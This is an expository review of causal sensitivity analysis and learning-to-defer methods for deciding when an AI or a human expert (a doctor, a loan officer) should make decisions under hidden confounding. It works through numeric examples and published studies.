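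AI advice is harder to assess with bounds from past decisions. Guerdan and colleagues assume that the proposed policy uses only recorded features, and note that the bounds tend to be uninformative if it can also use unrecorded ones. A doctor who receives a model's recommendation and also examines the patient uses both. The method can still compare a doctor with AI support to the model alone when the supported doctor is the current policy and the model is the proposed replacement.

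### Enrolling patients in a care programme

Guerdan and colleagues made that comparison with data on a programme for high-risk patients. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, whose 2019 study examined racial bias in a health-care algorithm, released the data as about 48,000 synthetic records that preserve the averages and correlations of the originals. Physicians had decided whom to enrol after seeing an algorithm's risk score and talking to the patient. The proposed alternative would select patients whose predicted cost was above the 55th percentile, with no physician involved.

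The measure was negative predictive value, the share of patients left out by a policy who are correctly left out. With Γ = 1.2, the intervals for the difference excluded zero in the whole population and in every subgroup except White patients under 65, indicating that the algorithm alone would do worse than the physicians with the algorithm. Separate bounds excluded zero only for patients aged 65 and over. The algorithm alone also had a higher expected cost when missing a sick patient was ten times as costly as enrolling a healthy one.

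These results suggest that physicians with the algorithm did better than the algorithm alone. Complementarity also requires that they do better than physicians without the algorithm, but the data contain no physicians working without it.

The evidence is weak even for that half. Physicians had enrolled only about 1 percent of patients, so the intervals were uninformative without strong assumptions. Guerdan and colleagues therefore kept all 452 enrolled patients and drew 2,000 of the others at random, which raised the enrolment rate to about 18 percent. They used 60 percent of these 2,452 records for the comparison and the rest to fit the cost model. They say the findings are not a conclusive assessment, because the analysis was narrow and used synthetic data.

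A Γ of 1.2 is also low for physicians who talked to their patients. If the records suggest an 18 percent chance of enrolment, this value allows the true chance to be between about 15 and 21 percent. Something important that a physician learned in conversation could easily move the chance outside that range.

More records would not have made up for the low enrolment rate. In a simulation by Guerdan and colleagues, a subgroup with 8 percent of the people and a selection rate of 65 percent had tighter bounds than the whole population, which had a selection rate of 50 percent.

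### Limits on outcomes instead of decisions

Rambachan and colleagues object that limits on past decisions are hard to reason about, because an analyst may have little idea how far a judge's impressions shifted the odds of release. They propose limiting the outcomes directly. The analyst states how far the outcome rate among people who were not selected can differ from the rate among selected people with the same recorded features.

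The overall rate is then the rate among the selected, plus the share not selected times the assumed difference. The judge in the earlier bail example released 60 of 100 defendants, of whom 20 percent failed to return. Suppose the detained defendants were at least as likely to fail as those released, but at most twice as likely. Their rate is then between 20 and 40 percent, and the overall rate is between 20 and 28 percent. Without this assumption, the range is much wider, from 12 to 52 percent.

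A limit on outcomes is also a weaker assumption than one on decisions. The marginal sensitivity model with Γ = 2 implies that the two outcome rates differ by at most a factor of two, but rates within a factor of two do not imply Γ = 2. Analysts can base limits on other evidence. In an example from Rambachan and colleagues, a rejected mortgage applicant's default on a credit card can stand in for default on the mortgage if the two are as closely related among rejected applicants as among accepted ones.

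They applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third received funding, and 2 percent of the funded loans defaulted within five months. A credit score trained on funded loans had a mean squared error of 0.143 if there was no hidden confounding. If unfunded applicants were up to twice as likely to default as similar funded ones, the error could be anywhere from 0.138 to 0.182. (A score that predicted no defaults at all would have an error of only about 0.02 among funded loans, so the width of the range is more informative than its level.)

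The score's ability to rank applicants was more sensitive to the assumption. A common measure of this ability is the area under the curve, the probability that the score rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The estimate was 0.637 without hidden confounding. If unfunded applicants could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default, the estimate ranged from 0.575, little better than guessing, to 0.705.

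Some conclusions held under more confounding than others. The score had a larger error for applicants with below-median incomes, 0.169 compared with 0.136, and this gap could disappear only if the default ratio could reach 1.69. If the bank funded only the third of applicants with the lowest predicted risk, switching to a score that allowed for a ratio of up to two would also reverse the decision on 10.1 percent of all applications.

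These bounds apply to a model's performance, not to the difference between its performance and the loan officers'. Subtracting a separate range for the officers would bring back the uncertainty that cancelling removes. Liu and colleagues also bound an algorithm's accuracy and fairness when the judge saw more than the algorithm does, but only for specific loss functions.

### Choosing Γ

Nothing in the file determines Γ. Oprescu and colleagues describe two ways to approach the choice. One is to find the breakdown value and ask whether confounding that strong is plausible. In the doctor's case, this means asking whether she could notice something that triples the odds of treatment or cuts them to a third. The other is benchmarking, in which the analyst leaves out one recorded feature, such as age, estimates the propensities again and measures how much the odds of treatment change. If the largest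 change is a factor of 1.8, an unrecorded feature as important as age would correspond to Γ = 1.8.

*Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) combines the two approaches in data on right-heart catheterization, a procedure that measures pressures inside the heart. The records suggested that patients who had the procedure were less likely to survive 30 days. Of the 47 recorded features, only eight or nine, depending on the method, gave a Γ below the breakdown value. A hidden factor no stronger than most of the recorded ones could therefore explain the result, and the study draws no conclusion about harm.

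Some data provide a better basis for choosing Γ than recorded features do. In a study of a job-training programme, a lottery decided which of 9,223 applicants were eligible. About 23 percent did not follow their assignment, so the lottery gave only bounds on the effect of training. Jin and colleagues chose the smallest Γ whose lower bounds were no higher than the lottery's for 80 percent of applicants. That Γ was 2.5 when they bounded the effect of training directly and 4.5 when they bounded earnings with and without training separately. The two values differ even though they come from the same people and lottery, so neither is simply the strength of the confounding.

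*Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) explains that benchmarking against recorded features under the marginal sensitivity model requires assuming that leaving out the hidden factor causes the same worst-case error as leaving out the recorded one. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) stresses that benchmark values imply no limit on the actual confounder unless it is comparable to the recorded features in a strong sense. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) warns that such comparisons cannot rule out confounding.

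The assumption is particularly doubtful for expert decisions. Hospitals record what fits into a form, and a doctor's private information often doesn't, such as how a patient walks into the room. There is no reason to assume that this information matters no more than what is recorded. Recorded features also overlap, so leaving out one laboratory result may change little because several others reflect the same illness, whereas the recorded features may not reflect the doctor's impression at all. Leaving out several features at once helps with the overlap, and *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) describes a way to do this.

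Benchmarks are also subject to sampling error. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) considers whether the death of a sibling affects a child's education. The data do not record whether the sibling who died was disabled, and the benchmark for this missing factor is whether the mother had a teenage birth. Even assuming that disability mattered no more than a teenage birth, the comparison was inconclusive after allowing for statistical uncertainty in both estimates.

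If no defensible Γ gives a clear answer, the choice between doctor and AI depends on how the hospital treats uncertainty. In Gao and Yin's example, the AI is between 0.2 worse and 0.55 better than the doctor at Γ = 4. A hospital that requires an improvement even in the worst case would keep the doctor. One that compares the largest possible gain with the largest possible loss would choose the AI, which would be a mistake here. Jesson and colleagues suggest making no automatic recommendation for patients whose interval is too wide and consulting an expert about them instead.

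## Choosing which cases to leave to the expert

It may be possible to divide cases between an AI and a doctor even when nobody can tell which is better overall. Researchers call this learning to defer. They use past records to train a policy for the AI and a router, the rule that decides which cases the AI keeps. If the doctor who produced the records also takes the deferred cases, and decides them as she did before, her recorded results already show what deferral would achieve, so only the AI's results need bounds. In Gao and Yin's example at g = 0.3, the doctor's recorded average is 1.2 and the AI's lowest possible gain is 1.0 at Γ = 4, so a router can leave these patients to her.

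### Deferring when the better treatment is uncertain

The simplest routing rule considers only the effect of treatment. Jesson and colleagues bound this effect for patients with a given record and send the case to an expert if the interval contains zero. They tested the rule on data from the Infant Health and Development Program, a trial of child care and home visits for premature infants with low birth weights. They used the infants' real features with simulated outcomes and hid one feature from the model. They then withheld recommendations for the infants whose intervals reached zero at the smallest values of Γ. The model's error rate on the remaining cases fell as they withheld more. It fell further when the intervals also reflected the model's uncertainty about infants unlike those in its training data. The test did not measure how well an expert would have handled the withheld cases.

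The rule has the same gap because it compares two treatments and doesn't compare the AI with the expert. At g = 0.3 and Γ = 4, the lower bound on the treatment effect is 0.125, so the rule lets the AI treat everyone, although the doctor does 0.2 better. The records show which treatment is better for the group as a whole, but the doctor can tell which patients are exceptions.

*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of deferral in a framework for hospitals. The team applied it to patients with acute heart failure who developed kidney injury, for whom doctors find it hard to choose a dose of diuretics (drugs that remove fluid). The results suggest that the recommendations could improve outcomes over current practice. The study used real patients and doctors' decisions, but Gutman and colleagues note that estimates of such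 improvements from records commonly assume no hidden confounding.

Scoring the expert's own results closes the gap. Ruijiang Gao and colleagues did this in 2021 with a method that trained a policy and a router together, but they assumed no hidden confounding. In the example, their method would estimate the AI's gain at 1.6 and never defer to the expert.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption but doesn't use the expert's results. When the policy abstains, it is credited with the average of the two potential outcomes plus a fixed bonus. In the example, the bonus would have to be 0.45 to match the doctor, because she does that much better than a coin toss. To set it correctly, an analyst would need to know how well she reads the hidden sign, which her recorded average already reflects.

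### Training against the worst case

Gao and Yin's method, ConfHAI, uses the recorded results for cases deferred to the expert and makes worst-case assumptions about the cases the AI decides. Training alternates between two steps.

The first step finds the weights, within the limits set by Γ, that make the AI's average loss as high as possible. There are too many combinations to try them all, but Gao and Yin prove that every worst-case weight is at its lower or upper limit, and that the patients with the largest losses have weights at the upper limit. The program can therefore sort the patients by loss and start with every weight at its lower limit. It then raises one weight at a time to its upper limit, beginning with the largest loss, and stops when the average begins to fall.

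Suppose four treated patients had losses of 0, 2, 5 and 6, and the AI would treat all of them. With a nominal weight of 2 and Γ = 4, each weight can be anywhere from 1.25 to 5. The average loss is 3.25 with all four weights at 1.25. Raising the weight of the patient with a loss of 6 increases the average to 4.43, and raising the next patient's weight increases it to 4.6. Raising a third would reduce it to 4.0, so the worst case is 4.6. (In the full method, the program first multiplies each loss by the probability that the AI would keep the case and make the recorded decision, minus the probability that a baseline policy would make that decision.)

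The second step adjusts the policy and the router slightly to reduce this worst-case loss. The program then finds new weights and repeats the adjustment. Training the policy and router together lets a simple AI model specialise, since it has to do well only on the cases the router does not send to the expert.

Gao and Yin express the result as an improvement over a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the decision. If the baseline is the doctor, deferring every case to her gives an improvement of exactly zero, so the system departs from her decisions only when the AI is better even in the worst case. If the baseline is never treating, treating no one gives an improvement of exactly zero. The value of this baseline also needs bounds, because the data don't show how the patients the doctor treated would have done without treatment.

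Suppose an analyst assumes Γ = 4 for a doctor who is really guessing and whose decisions yield 0.75 on average. Under ConfHAI's bounds, treating no one could yield as much as 0.8, so neither deferring to the doctor nor treating everyone is sure to beat it. ConfHAI would then treat no one, which actually yields 0.5, even though treating everyone would yield 1.0. Under a sharp bound, treating no one could yield at most 0.69, and the method would defer to the doctor. Gao and Yin used never treating as the baseline in their experiments, and they name sharper bounds as a possible improvement.

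They also prove that if the true weights lie within the assumed limits, the real improvement is very likely to be at least the worst-case estimate minus an error that shrinks as the sample grows. After training, an analyst can compute the team's worst-case improvement over the doctor and over a candidate AI policy. If both estimates are positive in a large enough sample, the team very likely outperforms the doctor and the AI policy.

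The guarantee can require a very large dataset. Suppose losses range from −1 to 1, deferral adds no loss, and every decision had a true probability of at least 0.1. With two treatments and 95 percent confidence, one of the guarantee's error terms falls to 0.1 only with about 420 million records. The guarantee is therefore of little use to a single hospital.

ConfHAI can also choose among several experts, each with a different Γ. To estimate what would happen if a particular expert took a case, it divides her recorded results by the probability that she received cases of that kind. If she saw a fifth of them, each result counts five times. This works only if past assignments depended on recorded features alone. If a clinic sent its sickest-looking patients to the senior doctor, her results would be confounded as well, and deferral would lose its main advantage, which is that the expert's results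 need no correction.

### Giving each option a cost

Ghoummaid and Shalit, in *When to Act and When to Ask* (2024), criticise weighting methods because they mainly use past cases in which the new policy agrees with the old decision. Their method, CARED, first estimates bounds on the average outcome under each treatment, using the method of Oprescu and colleagues. It then frames the problem as a classification task with three possible answers: treat, do not treat, or defer.

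Suppose a patient's outcome, where higher is better, has bounds of 3 to 7 with treatment and 4 to 6 without it. The doctor treated the patient, and the outcome was 6.

| Option | How CARED sets the cost | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | Highest outcome if untreated minus lowest if treated | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Do not treat | Highest outcome if treated minus lowest if untreated | 7 − 4 = 3 |
| Defer | Lowest outcome under the option the doctor rejected minus the actual outcome | 4 − 6 = −2 |

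Deferral has the lowest loss for this patient. Training weights each answer by the highest loss minus that answer's own loss, which gives deferral a weight of 5 and the other two answers a weight of 0, so this patient counts only towards deferral.

The first two costs are the most the AI could lose by making the wrong choice. The deferral cost uses the lowest outcome under the option the doctor rejected. The rule therefore assumes the worst case for the AI and the best case for the doctor. Ghoummaid and Shalit call this deferral cost conservative and also offer an optimistic one, which uses the highest outcome under the rejected option. The optimistic version raises this patient's deferral cost to 0 and makes deferral less common in general.

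CARED can still overrule a doctor. In one of Ghoummaid and Shalit's examples, the bounds are 5 to 9 with treatment and 1 to 4 without it. The doctor withheld treatment and the outcome was 2. The cost of deferring is 5 − 2 = 3 and the cost of treating is 4 − 5 = −1, so treatment has the lowest cost.

A new patient's outcome is unknown, and the model doesn't use the doctor's choice for that patient as an input. It must give the same answer for everyone with the same record, so it relies on average costs. For Gao and Yin's doctor at g = 0.3 and Γ = 4, treating everyone has a cost of −0.125. The conservative cost of deferral averages −0.45, which is lower, so CARED correctly leaves these patients to her. The optimistic cost averages 0.11, and using it would assign them to the AI.

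Ghoummaid and Shalit prove that picking the option with the lowest cost does at least as well as both the expert and the interval rule for any past patient whose two potential outcomes lie within the bounds. This condition is much stronger than requiring correct bounds on the average. In Gao and Yin's example, a treated patient gains either 0 or 2, while the average gain from treatment is between 1.0 and 1.75. Neither value lies within those bounds, so the theorem covers none of these patients.

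### Deferring according to overlap

In *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that CARED's deferral cost depends on a single noisy outcome. In their example, a patient's bounds are 8 to 18 with treatment and 5 to 15 without it, and the expert chose treatment. The conservative deferral cost is 5 − 17 = −12 if the outcome was 17, but 5 − 9 = −4 if it was 9, although the record and the decision are the same.

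Their method trains the model to match probabilities that depend only on the bounds. The probability of deferral is the length of the overlap between the two intervals divided by the length of their combined range. Here the overlap runs from 8 to 15 and the combined range from 5 to 18, so the probability is 7/13, or 0.54. To choose between treatments, the method compares the midpoints, 13 and 10, and shrinks the difference when the combined range is wide. This gives treatment a probability of 0.61 and no treatment 0.39. These two add up to 1 because the method handles the deferral probability separately. The system then takes the option with the highest of the three probabilities.

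If the model matched these figures exactly, the AI would treat this patient, because 0.61 is more than 0.54. One of the two treatments always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the system can defer only when the intervals overlap by more than half of their combined length.

The objection to CARED is reasonable for small samples, where a few unusual outcomes could change what the model learns. But in this example, CARED's costs for treating and not treating are 7 and 13, so it would defer to the expert with an outcome of either 17 or 9. With many similar patients, the noise also averages out. Li and colleagues leave the outcomes of the expert's decisions out of the deferral probability, which discards the direct evidence of how well she does. Two experts with the same bounds get the same deferral probability even if one has much better results.

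They prove that a model with a low training error comes close to the policy their probabilities define, but not that this policy is the best way to divide cases between the AI and the expert.

### The same rules applied to three doctors

The table below compares the rules on the same cases, using three versions of the doctor in Gao and Yin's example and assuming Γ = 4 for all of them. The first doctor is right four times in five, the second guesses, and the third misreads the sign and is right one time in five. Γ = 4 is correct for the first and third but too high for the second. Treating everyone actually yields 1.0 in all three versions.

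| Rule | Skilled doctor (averages 1.2) | Guessing doctor (averages 0.75) | Misreading doctor (averages 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice | Doctor | AI treats everyone | AI treats everyone |
| Defer if the effect interval contains zero | AI treats everyone | Doctor | Doctor |
| ConfHAI, baseline is the doctor | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |
| ConfHAI, baseline is never treating | Doctor | AI treats no one | AI treats no one |
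| CARED, conservative | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |
| CARED, optimistic | AI treats everyone | AI treats everyone | AI treats everyone |
| Causal target | AI treats everyone | AI treats everyone | AI treats everyone |

No rule makes the best choice for all three doctors. Four of the six rules each make the same choice for all three, so at this Γ they mostly favor one side.

If Γ were set to its correct value of 1 for the guessing doctor, ConfHAI and conservative CARED would both switch to the AI. But a correct Γ doesn't help with the misreading doctor. Her treated patients gained 0.4 on average, but under ConfHAI's bounds with Γ = 4, treating everyone could yield as little as 0.12. This would happen if few patients benefited and she had skilfully picked out those who did. The file can't rule this out, so a cautious rule leaves the decisions to her.

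### Tests with simulated experts

Researchers have tested these methods mostly on data in which they created the confounding themselves. They could then calculate the true result of any policy, which is impossible with ordinary records.

| Data | Real | Simulated or constructed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patients | Nothing | Patients, doctors, outcomes and confounding |
| Home-equity loans | Applicants' features and credit status | Loan officers, losses and confounding |
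| International Stroke Trial | Patients' features | Physicians, outcomes predicted by a model, and confounding |
| Scientific sentences | Sentences and five annotators' labels | Losses, and confounding made by deleting records |
| Infant Health and Development Program | Infants' features and original treatments | Outcomes, part of the expert's decisions, and confounding made by hiding a feature |

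Gao and Yin ran the first four tests. Their synthetic patients have five recorded features, and the simulated doctors also see an unrecorded sign of which treatment is better for each patient. The true Γ is about 12, which means that a doctor makes the right choice 92 percent of the time when the recorded features suggest even odds. ConfHAI did better than the doctors when the assumed Γ was close to 12, but a robust AI without deferral almost never did. When the assumed Γ was low, the robust methods performed much like those that ignore confounding. In a further test, the three doctors had Γ values of about 2.7, 12 and 55, and choosing among them individually improved the results.

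The loan data contain 10,459 applications for home-equity credit, and Gao and Yin used a tenth of them for training in each of ten runs. They simulated three loan officers, two with Γ of about 1.1 and one with Γ of about 2.7. The average loss was 0 for rejecting an applicant, −2 for approving a good one and 2 for approving a bad one. Each human decision added 0.1 to the loss.

For the stroke test, Gao and Yin used 7,288 patients from a trial that had compared aspirin and heparin (a drug that prevents clotting). Of these, 2,430 had received both drugs and 4,858 aspirin alone. The trial had assigned treatments at random, so its original data had no unobserved confounding. Gao and Yin replaced the assignments with the choices of three simulated physicians and used a model to predict each patient's outcome under each treatment. The outcome was a score that combined events such as death, another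 stroke and full recovery.

The baseline policy was to treat nobody, which for loans means approving nobody, so improving on it is a modest achievement. ConfHAI and its version for several experts did best on both the loan and stroke datasets when the assumed Γ was correct. They still improved on the baseline, but by less, when the assumed Γ was too high for two of the three experts. The method that ignores confounding also improved on the baseline in the loan data, but not consistently in the stroke data.

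Of the datasets in these tests, only the sentence data consist entirely of decisions by real people. Five annotators had labelled sentences as scientific or not, and Gao and Yin assigned an average loss of −1 to a correct label and 1 to a wrong one. To create confounding, they deleted the fifth of records with the highest losses among sentences labelled scientific, and the fifth with the lowest losses among the others. ConfHAI did best across a wide range of Γ, but the confounding came from the deletions, not from anything the annotators knew. Deleting records by outcome also distorts the annotators' recorded results, and ConfHAI relies on those results being accurate.

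Ghoummaid and Shalit repeated the synthetic test ten times, each with 2,000 patients for training and 10,000 for testing. CARED did better than the simulated doctor at every assumed Γ, whereas ConfHAI did so only near the true value. They also ran tests on 1,000 versions of the infant data, with an expert who always chose the better treatment if the mother had worked during pregnancy, which was the case for 59 percent of the infants. CARED did best when it deferred about 60 percent of cases, which suggests it had found the group in which the expert was perfect. That group was unusually easy to find, because a single recorded feature defined it.

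Li and colleagues used the same synthetic design and found that CARED did much worse when the assumed Γ was far from the true one, which contradicts Ghoummaid and Shalit's result. The discrepancy may come from how each team implemented CARED, and it is a reason to be cautious about the rankings in all three papers, each of which favours its own method.

In 200 versions of the infant data, Li and colleagues' method achieved better results than nearly all the other methods while deferring less than a third as often as CARED. Giving deferral more weight in training raised the deferral rate but left the results about the same. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the model defers the truly uncertain cases. It could also mean that the expert and the AI did equally well on the additional cases, so deferring them only added to the expert's workload.

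In Gao and Yin's simulated data, the hidden information always pointed the doctors towards the better treatment. The results therefore don't show how ConfHAI would handle experts who misread what they see.

### Whether the expert's behaviour stays the same

All three methods assume that the expert will decide deferred cases as she did in the past. Ghoummaid and Shalit acknowledge that introducing an AI system might change how experts behave. They add that CARED can't be directly applied to a different expert, since nobody knows what would have happened to the past patients under that expert's decisions. A hospital whose staff has changed may therefore need new records.

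A different mix of cases doesn't break the assumption by itself. The router uses only recorded features, so if it sends the doctor all patients with a given record, she sees the same range of patients within that group as before. Her past average for that group still applies if she would make the same decision for each patient.

But she might not. With fewer patients, she could spend longer with each and notice more. If the AI takes all the easy cases, she could also tire faster or lose her sense of what a typical patient looks like. She might also assume that any case the AI refers to her is unusual. In the earlier example of hidden complementarity, the team would lose all of its advantage over the AI if the doctor's accuracy on younger patients fell from 80 to 67 percent. Researchers can't tell from records made before the change whether her accuracy will rise or fall. Ghoummaid and Shalit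 conclude that they would have to test and model experts' behaviour under the new conditions.

### What Γ measures when it sets the workload

Ghoummaid and Shalit suggest that a hospital might not need to know the true Γ. Raising Γ widens the bounds, which tends to increase the number of deferred cases, so the hospital could choose the value that gives its doctors a manageable workload.

A Γ chosen to fill the doctors' schedule reflects how many cases they can take rather than how strongly hidden information influenced their decisions. Two hospitals with identical records but different staffing would use different values, although at most one value could match the actual confounding. There would also be no reason to think that the AI's true results lie within the resulting bounds.

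The tuned value could still be useful if the first cases deferred were those in which the doctor had the greatest advantage. That may have happened in the infant data, where CARED did best at about the right deferral rate. But the order of deferral can also be the reverse of what the hospital needs. In the example of hidden complementarity, the doctor's skill with younger patients inflates the AI's estimated gain for them, so it takes a larger Γ to cast doubt on that gain. Conservative CARED starts to defer the older patients at Γ = 1.8, but the younger ones only at about 3.1.

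A hospital that wanted to defer half its patients might therefore choose Γ = 2.5. It would send the doctor the older patients, about whom she can only guess, and leave the younger ones to the AI. This team would average 0.875, compared with 0.975 for the doctor alone and 1.0 for the AI alone. Sending the doctor the younger patients and leaving the older ones to the AI would average 1.1 with the same workload.

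## Testing whether the expert knows something the model does not

A hospital could divide patients between a doctor and an AI more sensibly if it knew which patients the doctor has information about that the AI lacks. Her past decisions can help identify them. Suppose two patients have identical records, and she admits one and sends the other home. If the admitted patient turns out to be sicker, she may just have been lucky. If this happens in pair after pair, she is probably using information that isn't in the records.

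### Swapping the expert's decisions

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turn this idea into a statistical test. They treat the expert's decision as a prediction, Ŷ, of the outcome Y. Their null hypothesis is that, among cases with the same recorded features X, the prediction is independent of the outcome:

H₀: Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

The hypothesis holds if the expert has no private information, if that information is unrelated to the outcome, or if the expert ignores it.

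To test whether the expert knows something the model does not, the analyst pairs cases with identical or nearly identical recorded features, then tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions. If the expert can tell the two cases apart, swapping will usually add errors. If not, it will remove errors as often as it adds them. The analyst repeats the coin tosses perhaps 1,000 times, producing a shuffled dataset each time. The p-value is the share of shuffled datasets with fewer errors than the real one, counting about half of any ties. A small p-value means the expert would rarely have done so well by chance.

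With yes-or-no predictions and outcomes, a swap changes the number of errors only if the two patients had different predictions and different outcomes. Suppose 100 pairs include six like this, and the expert was right about both patients in five of them and wrong about both in the sixth. Tossing a coin to decide whether to swap each of these six pairs gives 64 equally likely results. One result has fewer errors than the real data (swapping only the sixth pair), and six have the same number (swapping nothing, or swapping the sixth pair and one of the other five). Counting each tie as half, the p-value is (1 + 3)/64, or about 0.06.

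### Emergency physicians and a bleeding score

Those counts come from Alur and colleagues' study of 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding at three hospitals, where emergency physicians decided whom to admit. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, rates such patients' risk from 0 to 23 using nine features, including blood pressure and haemoglobin. Alur and colleagues treated admission as a prediction that the patient would need an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return within 30 days of being sent home. They matched patients on the nine features.

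| Pairs | p-value | Physicians right about both | Physicians wrong about both | Pairs with different features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.061 | 5 | 1 | None |
| 250 | 0.003 | 12 | 1 | None |
| 500 | below 0.001 | 21 | 2 | None |
| 1,000 | below 0.001 | 42 | 2 | None |
| 1,808 | below 0.001 | 66 | 4 | 265 |

With 1,000 pairs, the physicians were right about both patients 42 times and wrong about both twice, which is strong evidence that they used something beyond the nine features. With 100 pairs, the same physicians would have failed the test at the usual 5 percent level, so a failed test may simply mean that there were too few informative pairs.

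The physicians passed the test even though their decisions were less accurate than a simple rule. About 42 percent of patients had one of the adverse outcomes, but the physicians admitted 86 percent, so their decisions were correct only 55 percent of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct 60 percent of the time and included 98 percent of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99 percent for the physicians. An expert can make poor use of the recorded features and still notice something useful that those features leave out.

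That information is private only with respect to the nine features. For example, the score doesn't include blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. A physician can ask about them, but some patients' electronic records also list them, so a model given the full record might recover part of the physicians' advantage.

Adding features makes matching harder. If the recorded features of paired patients differ slightly, the expert may have treated the patients differently for that reason. Alur and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of these false alarms, but it rises quickly. If the chance of seeing the predictions in their actual order within each pair is 51 percent instead of 50, the limit for 100 pairs rises by about 63 percentage points. They acknowledge that their test does not scale naturally to many features.

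The test also detects only experts who do better than chance. If a physician consistently misread a useful sign, swapping her decisions would reduce the number of errors, so her p-value would be close to 1. Her decisions would still contain information, which an analyst could use by reversing them.

### When the decision changes the outcome

The test requires an outcome for every case, whatever the expert decided, and the decision must not affect that outcome. The bleeding study comes close to meeting these conditions. A specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides on urgent procedures, and the hospitals could see whether discharged patients returned. But admission may still affect the outcome, because an admitted patient might have a procedure that counts as an adverse outcome, while a similar patient sent home recovers without one. That would make the physicians look better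 informed than they were.

In Gao and Yin's drug example, the test can fail in both directions. Suppose the doctor guesses. Half of her treated patients gain 2, half of her untreated patients gain 1, and the rest gain nothing. Her decision is related to the outcome, so with a large enough sample the test would wrongly indicate that she has private information. Now suppose she is right four times in five, but the hospital records only whether each patient gained anything. Eighty percent did in both groups, so the test would not detect her private information.

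*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advising, where decisions are meant to change outcomes. It checks whether advisers' actions are related to students' later outcomes after accounting for administrative data. Under the paper's definition, advisers' actions are expertly targeted only if this relationship exists, and the paper treats it as suggesting that advisers may be using information outside those data. But the advice could also produce the relationship on its own by changing students' outcomes.

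### Cases that a model cannot tell apart

Exact matching on even nine features leaves most groups very small. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, found 669 distinct combinations of features among 2,893 of the bleeding patients. The physicians' decisions were informative on average, but most groups had too few patients to show whether the decisions were informative within that group.

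Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore group cases that a chosen class of models can't usefully distinguish, even if their features differ. A group S qualifies if, for every model f in the class,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

where α is a small number. No model in the class then says much about who within the group will have the outcome. If the expert's predictions do, combining them with the model's grouping can beat every model in the class.

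Suppose half the patients in such a group have a disease, and a doctor correctly classifies 80 percent of those with it and 80 percent of those without it. Assigning every patient a 50 percent risk gives a mean squared error of 0.25. Assigning 80 percent when she diagnoses the disease and 20 percent when she does not reduces the error to 0.16. The paper proves that the reduction is at least four times the squared covariance between her predictions and the outcomes, minus a small allowance for α. Here the covariance is 0.15, so the guaranteed reduction before the allowance is 0.09, which equals the actual reduction.

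An advantage found this way need not come from private information, because the expert may use the recorded features better than the models do. The paper's main test used 500 chest X-rays, eight algorithms and three radiologists who saw only the X-rays. On the 148 images where every algorithm diagnosed a partly or fully collapsed lung, each radiologist's answers correlated better than the algorithms' with the reference diagnosis, which was the majority view of five other radiologists.

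The practical gain was small. The reported rates imply that 106 of the 148 images were positive, so the algorithms were right 106 times. The radiologists were right 107, 97 and 107 times.

In the paper's other test, people did have extra information. They saw photographs of teams that had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each team had succeeded, while the model had only 33 features taken from each photograph, such as the number of people in it. The model was right 72.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.3 percent for the best group of people. But among photographs for which the model made similar predictions, people's guesses still helped predict which teams had succeeded.

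The 2024 study of bleeding patients reached a similar result. Physicians' decisions were still related to outcomes within seven groups of patients that simple decision trees could not divide further. But when Alur and colleagues added those decisions to the predictions for 724 other patients, the mean squared error fell from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which was not a significant improvement. Physicians admitted 86 percent of patients, so their decisions give little information about how they would rank them. Using physicians' decisions only in selected groups might still help, especially if missing a serious bleed is worse than an unnecessary admission.

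### Using the doctor's intention as an input

For treatments that change outcomes, *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet, 2024) instead proposes asking the doctor what she would do and giving her answer to the algorithm along with the recorded features. Superoptimal is the paper's term for the best rule that can use both. This rule is at least as good as both the doctor's own decisions and the best rule based on recorded features alone, because the rules it is chosen from include the one that always follows her answer and all those that ignore it.

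For a choice between two treatments, their result reduces to comparing three averages for patients with the same record: the outcome if all were treated, the outcome if none were, and the outcome of the doctor's own choices. If the doctor's average is the highest, the rule follows her choice. If it lies between the other two, the rule gives everyone the better treatment. If it is the lowest, the rule does the opposite of what she intends.

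In Gao and Yin's example, treating everyone yields 1.0 and treating no one yields 0.5.

| Doctor | Doctor's average | Superoptimal rule | Rule's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right four times in five | 1.2 | Follow her | 1.2 |
| Guessing | 0.75 | Treat everyone | 1.0 |
| Right one time in five | 0.3 | Do the opposite | 1.2 |

The doctor who misreads the sign is as useful as the skilled one if someone reverses her choices. None of the deferral rules tested on these three doctors made the best choice for all of them. The superoptimal rule makes the best choice for all three because it uses the true average outcome for each treatment, which cannot be calculated from the doctor's records.

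A randomized trial can supply those averages. Combined with records of the doctor's free choices for the same kind of patient, it also shows how the patients she did not treat would have fared with the drug. Suppose the trial finds that treating everyone yields an average gain of 1.0, and the records show that the skilled doctor treated half her patients, who gained 1.6 on average. The other half would have gained (1.0 − 0.5 × 1.6)/0.5 = 0.4 on average with the drug. They gained 0.8 without it, so on average she was right to withhold it.

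A trial could provide the same information by asking for the doctor's choice before assigning treatment at random, or by adding a third arm in which the doctor decides. An instrument (something that shifts the decision but has no other link to the outcome) can also provide it under further assumptions. If there is no hidden confounding, the doctor's intended choice adds no useful information, and the superoptimal rule is the same as the ordinary best rule.

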